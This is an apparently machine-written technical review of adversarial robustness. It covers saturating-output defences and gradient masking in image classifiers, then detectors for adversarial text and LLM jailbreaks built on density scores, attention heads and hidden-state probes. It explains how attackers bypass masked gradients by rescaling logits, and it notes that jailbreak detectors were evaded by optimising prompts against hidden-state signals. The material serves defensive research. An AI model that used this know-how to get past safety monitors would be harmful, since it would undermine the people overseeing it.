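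Large logits push the probability of the true class towards 1 and the others towards 0. In an untargeted attack, the loss uses the true class as its label, so every p_k − y_k is close to 0. In a targeted attack, the loss uses the target class as its label. The probability of that class is close to 0, so its p_k − y_k is close to −1 and the attack has a strong gradient. Katzir and Elovici (2019) derived this difference in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* and showed that even a targeted version of FGSM could get past distillation.

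The table compares the gradients for a confidently classified image. For the two squashed networks, the first number is p_k − y_k and the second is the saturation factor.

| Network | Untargeted attack, logit of true class | Targeted attack, logit of target class |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled | about 0 | about −1 |
| Sigmoid | −0.77 × 0 | −0.91 × 0 |
| Tanh | −0.55 × 0 | −0.94 × 0 |

Katzir and Elovici concluded that blocking targeted attacks would make a network unable to learn, because training relies on the same gradients as the attacks. Tuna and colleagues avoid this conflict by removing the temperature only after training, when the network no longer needs the gradients. Katzir and Elovici had suggested looking for a method of this kind.

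### The reported results

Tuna and colleagues trained small convolutional networks and attacked only images that the networks classified correctly. The attacker knew the weights but did not remove the added function. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on CIFAR-10. The first four attacks had an L∞ limit of 3/255, and the last two had an L2 limit of 0.798.

| Attack | Ordinary | Distilled | Sigmoid | Tanh |
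|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.4 | 13.9 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| BIM | 93.5 | 15.0 | 2.6 | 0.95 |
| Targeted FGSM | 22.8 | 21.4 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Targeted BIM | 57.4 | 57.2 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 100 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| DeepFool | 99.98 | 99.8 | 2.2 | 0.87 |

Clean accuracy was 84.0% for the ordinary network, 82.4% with the sigmoid and 80.2% with tanh. The sigmoid and tanh networks also used less dropout in training, so the added function may not explain the whole difference. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, and BIM's success rate at a perturbation limit of 0.2 fell from 98.2% to 0.23% with the sigmoid and 0.08% with tanh.

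Carlini and Wagner's attack normally gets around a saturated softmax by working from the logits, and it beat the distilled network every time, so the results for it look the most impressive. In the squashed networks, however, the values that enter the softmax are already saturated, so an attack that treats them as logits still faces vanishing gradients. Tuna and colleagues attribute DeepFool's failure to the extra nonlinearity in the output layer. Saturation is a simpler explanation, since DeepFool also needs gradients to estimate the nearest decision boundary.

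The results are also suspiciously good. At a limit of 6/255, the most successful attack on the sigmoid network was FGSM, with a success rate of 4.0%, which would leave the network with a robust accuracy of about 79%. That equals the best figure Tramèr could cite in 2022 for a limit of only 4/255, even though this network was small and had never trained on adversarial images.

### The same adversarial inputs remain

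The sigmoid and tanh are both strictly increasing, so for any two classes i and j,

σ(z_i) > σ(z_j) exactly when z_i > z_j.

The softmax also preserves the order of the logits, so the squashed network still predicts the class with the largest unsquashed logit. If the weights stay the same, removing the saturating function therefore doesn't change the predicted label of any image. The networks with and without the function have the same adversarial inputs at every perturbation limit, and the function can only make these inputs harder to find.

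An attacker who knows the weights can remove this obstacle by copying the network, deleting the function and dividing the logits by a constant such as T. They then attack the copy and submit the resulting image to the original network. Suppose the logits for an image are 60 for dog, −40 for cat and −50 for car. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh turns them into 1, −1 and −1, and the gradient is zero. Dividing the logits by 50 instead gives 1.2, −0.8 and −1, and the softmax probabilities are 0.80, 0.11 and 0.09. For an untargeted attack, p − y is (−0.20, 0.11, 0.09), which gives the attack a clear direction. If the attack then changes the logits to −3 for dog, 5 for cat and −20 for car, the original network labels the image "cat".

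Rounding creates a small exception. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh returns exactly 1 for inputs above about 9, and the sigmoid returns exactly 1 for inputs above about 17. If the attack leaves the dog logit at 30 and raises the cat logit to 40, both squashed values are 1, and the label depends on how the program breaks ties. The attacker can avoid the tie by continuing until the dog logit is low enough to break it.

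This argument compares two networks with the same weights, so it doesn't cover the effect of training with the function. The available evidence suggests that such training doesn't produce weights that make the network harder to fool. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that if a network is flexible enough to fit every training image, minimizing cross-entropy through a sigmoid or tanh pushes the function's inputs towards infinity. In their tests on CIFAR-10, tanh networks remained vulnerable when these inputs were large, even though the outputs were small. Training at a high temperature makes the inputs even larger.

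Kanai and colleagues therefore designed a function that peaks at an input between 2 and 3.24 and then falls slightly, so that raising the input past the peak does not lower the training loss. With this function and no adversarial training, a ResNet-18 kept 31.7% accuracy against the Square attack at 8/255, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary network. Because the function is not strictly increasing, it can change which class scores highest, so the argument above does not apply to it. Label smoothing, a standard training method that replaces the label 1 with a slightly smaller number, gave a similar accuracy of 27.6%.

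The closest direct test of saturation was on an earlier defence that pushed a network's hidden units, rather than its logits, into their flat ranges. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, rebuilt this defence with a small sigmoid network. Ordinary FGSM left the accuracy at 96.6%, but the entire gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of images, so the attack had not changed them. When they computed the gradients on a copy with less steep sigmoids and tested the resulting images on the original network, its accuracy fell to 1.7%.

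Tuna and colleagues did not report an attack of this kind on their networks. The few attacks that succeeded may have started from images whose logits were not saturated. This would match the test by Brendel and Bethge, where FGSM succeeded on 62% of the images that had a nonzero gradient.

### Checks for gradient masking

Tuna and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients. The disagreement is over whether this makes a network robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. They also listed five checks that a tester can run on any defence. The table applies these checks to the published results for the squashed networks.

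| Expected if the attacks work properly | Results for the squashed networks |
|---|---|
| Iterative attacks beat one-step attacks | The one-step attack won every time |
| A larger limit raises the success rate | Success hardly rose, and sometimes fell |
| Attacks that use the gradients beat attacks that don't | Not tested |
| With no limit on the change, attacks always succeed | Not tested |
| Random sampling finds nothing that gradient attacks miss | Not tested |

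The first check compares FGSM with BIM. BIM takes 20 steps and should do at least as well as FGSM, as it did on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. On the squashed networks, FGSM did better in all eight comparisons (two datasets, two limits and two functions). The second check compares an attack's success at two limits. An attacker with a larger limit can use every image allowed under the smaller one, so a proper search could not do worse. Yet doubling the limit on CIFAR-10 from 3/255 to 6/255 reduced FGSM's success against the sigmoid network from 4.07% to 4.04%, and doubling it on MNIST reduced BIM's success against the tanh network from 0.19% to 0.08%. Both signs of masking appear in the published tables, but the paper does not discuss them.

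Passing a check is weaker evidence than failing one. In *Improved Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) ran several of the checks on networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1. Raising the perturbation limit made PGD more successful, as it should, but adding iterations did not. Adversarial images made on an ordinary network also fooled the binary network more often than images PGD made on the binary network itself. Multiplying the logits by a suitable constant before computing the gradient solved the problem. This scaling does not change any predicted label, but it reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with binary weights under PGD from 27% to 0%.

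Attacks without gradients can also overestimate robustness. Square is the obvious candidate for the third check, and Tuna and colleagues describe it as able to break gradient masking, but they did not run it. Square relies on changes in the network's scores as it alters the image, and a saturated output barely changes until the label flips. When Gupta and Ajanthan tested a network with binary weights and activations, its accuracy was 21% under Square but 0.03% under PGD with rescaled logits. For a network with a saturated output, a tester would do better to attack the logits directly and to try adversarial images made on an ordinary network.

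However, rescaling may not make every attack work. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced Carlini and Wagner's attack, reports that dividing a distilled network's logits by T did not make FGSM work, and its authors could not explain why. Their own attack found an adversarial version of every image. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the L2 change needed for the easiest target class from 0.17 to 0.36, which is still very small.

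### Raising only the softmax temperature

A more recent proposal changes only the softmax temperature, without adding a saturating function. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained networks at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and tested and attacked them at a temperature of 1. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to 8/255.

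| Training temperature | Clean | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3 | 0 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 95.4 | 0.6 | 39.8 |
| 30 | 95.3 | 91.1 | 43.4 |
| 100 | 95.1 | 94.3 | 37.3 |

A network trained at a temperature of 100 produces much larger logits, so its softmax saturates at a temperature of 1, as it does after distillation. Katzir and Elovici had already found that training a single network at a high temperature works as well as the full two-network procedure. PGD therefore probably fails almost completely because of gradient masking here too, although Xuan and colleagues reason that attacking at a temperature of 1 leaves the gradients at full strength.

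Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not resist targeted attacks. They also count one of the losses in AutoAttack as targeted, because it aims at the wrong class with the highest logit. The Carlini–Wagner column is also weak evidence of robustness. That attack left the ordinary network with 19.2% accuracy, while PGD reduced it to zero, so the Carlini–Wagner attack missed some adversarial images.

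The temperature does change the network in other ways. Clean accuracy rose by about one percentage point, and accuracy on images with natural distortions such as blur rose from 72.5% to 74.9% at a temperature of 30. The feature vector h(x) also became closer to equidistant from the weight vectors of the wrong classes, similar to what reverse cross-entropy encourages. When Xuan and colleagues combined a temperature of 70 with adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 42.6% to 49.2%. This gain is more plausible, but they tested it only with 20-step PGD, the attack that masking affects most.

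High-temperature training may slightly improve robustness, even after correcting for masking. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found a small improvement in a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. An extremely confident version of the model kept 47% accuracy against an attack that replaces words, but only 19% after they rescaled its logits for the attacker. Training at a temperature of 200 raised accuracy after rescaling to 27%.

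## Applying the method to text classifiers and language models

The attack on the film-review model replaced whole words because words can't be adjusted by small amounts as pixel values can. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. An attacker who edits the text can only replace, add or remove tokens or characters, and can't take a small step along the gradient as FGSM and PGD do. Typical word-level attacks estimate which words most affect the prediction and try replacements until the label changes.

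Attacks on text can't use pixel distance to define a small change, so many use a separate model to turn the original and altered texts into vectors and require a minimum cosine similarity between them. With a minimum of 0.84, the attack TextFooler succeeded 99% of the time against a BERT classifier of film reviews. TF-adjusted, a stricter version that requires 0.98 and also limits how far each new word may differ from the old one, succeeded only 11% of the time. Even a high similarity doesn't guarantee that the meaning is the same, so the classifier's new label may be correct for some "adversarial" texts.

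The feature vector also needs a new definition, because a transformer computes one vector for every token at every layer. BERT and similar classifiers add a summary token at the start of the text and base their prediction on its final vector, so that vector serves as h(x). It has 768 entries in the standard version of BERT. In models that generate text, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so researchers usually use the vector of the last token in the prompt.

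### Density at the last layer of BERT

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the last-layer features of each class, much as in the Mahalanobis score. Their detector needs no adversarial examples. If the classifier predicts class t, the suspicion score is, up to a constant,

(z − μ_t)ᵀ Σ_t⁻¹ (z − μ_t) + log det Σ_t,

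where z is a compressed version of h(x), and each class has its own mean and covariance.

Yoo and colleagues compressed BERT's features with kernel PCA, which describes each text by its similarity to the training texts and keeps the 100 combinations of these similarities that vary most. The compression is necessary because some directions in the features have a variance of about 10⁻¹², so an error of 0.001 in the estimated mean along one of them adds a million to the squared distance.

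They also used the minimum covariance determinant estimator to keep unusual training texts from inflating the covariance. It searches for the most compact subset of the training points, by default slightly more than half of them, and computes the mean and covariance from that subset alone. Suppose a single feature has the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40. All five values give a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 16.8, so a new value of 20 looks ordinary. The four most compact values give a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3, which puts 20 more than 13 standard deviations from the mean.

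The table shows what each step contributed for BERT on IMDB film reviews attacked with TextFooler.

| Method | AUROC | Attacks caught at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian on all features | 0.945 | 86.3% |
| Gaussian after ordinary PCA | 0.952 | 89.5% |
| Gaussian after kernel PCA | 0.968 | 96.3% |
| Kernel PCA and robust covariance | 0.977 | 96.6% |

Ordinary PCA discards the low-variance directions, which Kamoi and Kobayashi had found most useful for detecting unfamiliar images, but discarding them helped slightly with text. On Yelp restaurant reviews, the plain Gaussian was inconsistent. Its AUROC against TextFooler was 0.963 with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, but only 0.665 with BERT itself. The full method reached 0.970 with RoBERTa and 0.964 with BERT.

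Yoo and colleagues tested both models on four datasets. Besides the two versions of TextFooler, they used PWWS, which takes synonyms from a dictionary-like database, and BAE, which uses BERT to suggest replacements. The next table gives the full method's AUROC with BERT.

| Dataset and median length | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, 161 words | 0.977 | 0.952 | 0.969 | 0.987 |
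| Yelp restaurant reviews, 152 words | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| AG News headlines, 44 words | 0.969 | 0.954 | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| SST-2 film-review sentences, 16 words | 0.877 | 0.866 | 0.810 | too few successes |

The method had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. It was weakest on SST-2, where it caught only 48% to 66% of attacks on BERT, even at a false positive rate of 10%. Yoo and colleagues suspect this is because the dataset's sentences are short. A much simpler detector, which relies on the tendency of attacks to introduce rare words, caught 80% of the PWWS attacks on SST-2, compared with 54% for the density score. However, it was tuned on examples of each attack.

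These tests excluded attacks that failed to change the label. When Yoo and colleagues included them, detection became much worse for BAE and TF-adjusted, the two attacks that fail most often. This is not a serious problem if the goal is to protect the classifier, because a failed attempt may be almost identical to the original text. It matters more to a company that wants to remove every manipulated review before measuring public opinion.

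The density score weakened only moderately against an attacker who knew about the method but not the model's parameters. This attacker kept changing words until the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong label. On IMDB with TextFooler, the AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.947 for BERT and from 0.986 to 0.929 for RoBERTa. The extra changes made the texts easier to detect by their rare words or unnatural phrasing. Attackers with full access could evade the density score, but their texts contained more grammatical errors and differed more from the originals. Evading detection had not visibly degraded the medical images.

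### Adding evidence from attention heads

*Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection* (Biju, Sriram et al., 2022) uses evidence from every layer of BERT. Each of the 12 layers contains 12 attention heads, units that control how much information each token takes from the others. For each text, the method finds a small set of heads that is enough to produce the network's prediction. It gives every head an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on), optimises the gates for ten rounds with the network's weights fixed, and keeps the heads whose gates rose fastest. Most texts need only 20 to 40 of the 144 heads.

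The detector is a small neural network that receives 161 numbers per text. Of these, 144 describe the gates. Another four describe the prediction after the method turns the active heads in the middle layers off and the inactive ones on. The last 13 come from classifiers attached to the earlier layers and record their predictions, how many of those predictions match the final label and how often they change from layer to layer.

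Biju and colleagues tested it on ten datasets with eleven kinds of attack. Accuracy ranged from 72.6% to 91.8% and averaged 83.3%. On SST-2, accuracy was 82.9% with the gates alone, 64.8% with the layer-by-layer predictions alone, and 90.7% with all the features together. So disagreement between layers, which looked promising for images, was a weak signal by itself in this test.

Neither paper tested the other's detector, and Biju and colleagues report accuracy instead of AUROC, so the results can be compared only roughly. With equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, the density score's detection rates at a 10% false positive rate correspond to an accuracy of 89% to 94% on IMDB and 69% to 78% on SST-2. The attention detector's accuracy was 81.2% on IMDB and 90.7% on SST-2. Density therefore seems to work better on IMDB's long reviews, and the attention detector on SST-2's short sentences.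 But the attacks differed, and Biju and colleagues included some that replace words with antonyms, which can reverse a review's meaning.

The attention detector also takes more work to use than the density score. It optimises the gates separately for every text, while the density score needs only the features from one ordinary pass through the network. It also needs adversarial examples for training. On SST-2, it was only 57.8% accurate on unseen attack types after training on a quarter of the types, and 82.7% accurate after training on three quarters. Its accuracy on the complete test set was similar each time, so the shortage of training examples probably accounts for most of the difference.

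### Why a generative model's last hidden state is different

Some language models are only classifiers, such as guard models, which label prompts as safe or unsafe. The image method applies to them almost unchanged because we can compute a mean activation for each class. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages the token vectors in a guard model's second-to-last layer and flags a prompt if its Mahalanobis distance from both class means is large.

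A generative model has no such classes. Its output layer scores every token in its vocabulary, and training shapes the last hidden state to predict the next token. At the end of a prompt, the next token is the first token of the reply. Two harmless prompts can therefore have very different last hidden states because their answers begin differently. A harmful prompt that the model is about to answer may also have a last hidden state similar to that of a harmless prompt.

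The null-space argument for using h(x) instead of the logits also fails for language models with large vocabularies. It relied on the classifier having far fewer classes than features, but Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used open model, has 4,096 features and about 128,000 possible next tokens. Its output matrix has far more rows than columns, so its null space may contain only the zero vector. If the matrix has rank 4,096, the logits determine the last hidden state completely, and using that state gives a detector no additional information. Anything more would have to come from earlier layers or other token positions.

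The inputs to detect also differ. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a request that it was trained to refuse. It need not be a slightly altered harmless prompt. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes jailbreaks as modified harmful requests, so the detector should reject the original too. Unlike an attack on an image classifier, a jailbreak has no limit ε on the size of the change and no clean input to start from. The detector has to separate harmful purposes from harmless ones across every topic and style, and a difference in topic between two datasets can easily look like a difference in purpose.

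### The last layer against the middle

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained linear classifiers, or probes, on the last token's hidden state in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Last-layer probes separated plain harmful requests from ordinary instructions with more than 98% accuracy when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that probes from different layers detected in AdvBench, a dataset they had not trained on.

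| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.0 | 38.4 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3 | 31.7 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5 | 46.0 | 43.4 |

The probe on the middle layer did best in two models and the probe on the last layer did best in one, but every probe missed more than half of the requests. Changing the dataset affected the results more than the choice of layer did.

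Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, found a clearer advantage for later middle layers, using a score that needs little training. They applied the model's output matrix to hidden states from earlier layers, as if they came from the last layer, to get a probability for each possible next token. At every position in the prompt, they measured the entropy of these probabilities, which is high when the model is uncertain. The best score was the share of steps from one token to the next at which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction was down for Llama and Qwen but up for Gemma, so it has to be estimated for each model.

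About 69% of the way through the network, this score had an average AUROC of 0.941 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.941 for Qwen3-8B and 0.759 for Gemma-7B. At the final layer, the AUROC was only slightly lower for Qwen (0.929) but close to chance for Gemma (0.567). A related score, which measures the overall trend in entropy, fell from 0.798 to 0.718 in Llama. Nikolenko and colleagues did not compare these scores with simple baselines such as prompt length, which can also affect entropy.

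Both studies mainly used plain harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues studied jailbreaks, and their results suggest why the last layer might be a poor choice for detecting them. At every layer, they compared each prompt's last-token state with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. Jailbreaks tended to resemble harmful prompts most in layers 16 to 20 and became more like harmless ones after about layer 22. At each layer, their detector ranks the reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. It then uses an isolation forest to flag unusual sequences of these averages across layers. On Llama-2-7B, its average AUROC over ten kinds of jailbreak was 0.94.

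Other results favour late layers. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), probe accuracy rose from 76% in shallow layers to a peak of 93% in later ones. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) reports that, in the last transformer block, normal and jailbreak prompts were on average twice as far apart as normal prompts were from each other. No layer is consistently best across these models, scores and datasets, so builders have to compare layers on their own models.

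### False alarms on harmless prompts

To measure false alarms, researchers use harmless requests that contain alarming words or closely resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process or what shoplifting methods a shopkeeper should look out for. OR-Bench and XSTest include collections of such requests, and JailbreakBench pairs its harmful requests with harmless ones on similar topics.

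Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained probes on an early and a middle layer of Vicuna-7B and set each probe's threshold to block about 1% of general instructions. Zhang and colleagues set their detector's threshold to block 5% of ordinary prompts and compared the detector with HSF, a classifier that uses the last layer's states for the final few tokens. The table shows both sets of results, with detection rates for plain harmful requests in the two probe rows and for jailbreaks in the other two.

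| Detector | Detected | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, OR-Bench | False alarms, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 1.3% | 1% | 7% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 1.8% | 15% | 26% |
| HSF, last layer | 38% | 5% | 32% | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues, all layers | 95% | 5% | 2% | not tested |

The middle-layer probe separated JailbreakBench's harmful and harmless requests well (AUROC 0.933), but its threshold did not suit these prompts. If the scores followed Gaussian distributions with equal variance, raising the threshold enough to reduce false alarms on the harmless requests to 1% would cut detection from 89% to about 42%. The early-layer probe raised few false alarms, but it was better at telling two harmless datasets apart (AUROC 0.866) than at telling harmful requests from harmless ones (0.643). Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that it mainly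 detected topic.

The choice of layers explains only part of the gap between HSF and the detector that uses all layers. A quarter of the all-layer detector's harmless reference prompts sounded alarming. When Zhang and colleagues added such prompts to HSF's training data, its false alarm rate on OR-Bench fell only to 27%, and its detection rate fell to 23%. But another detector in the same comparison used a single layer and had a false alarm rate of 3% on OR-Bench, while detecting 73% of jailbreaks.

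The entropy score did even worse when the clean set was JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which resemble the harmful ones. Its average AUROC was about 0.35 for Llama and Qwen and 0.44 for Gemma, so it tended to rate the harmless requests as more suspicious than the harmful ones.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their probes responded to harm or to wording. They kept the sentence structure of harmful requests but replaced the dangerous parts with innocent ones, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When the researchers rephrased them, the false alarm rate fell to 17% or less. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, so high accuracy there is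 little evidence that a probe detects more than vocabulary.

Training on more varied prompts may help. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested probes for prompt attacks on entire datasets held out of training, and still found an AUROC of 0.912. This is consistent with the low detection rates that Wang and colleagues found, because a probe can rank new prompts well even when its old threshold is wrong for them. To set the threshold, a builder therefore needs recent harmless prompts from the system's own users, including some that look alarming.

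In studies by Alotaibi and Ahmed and by Zhang and colleagues, attackers also defeated detectors of this kind by optimising their prompts against hidden-state signals.
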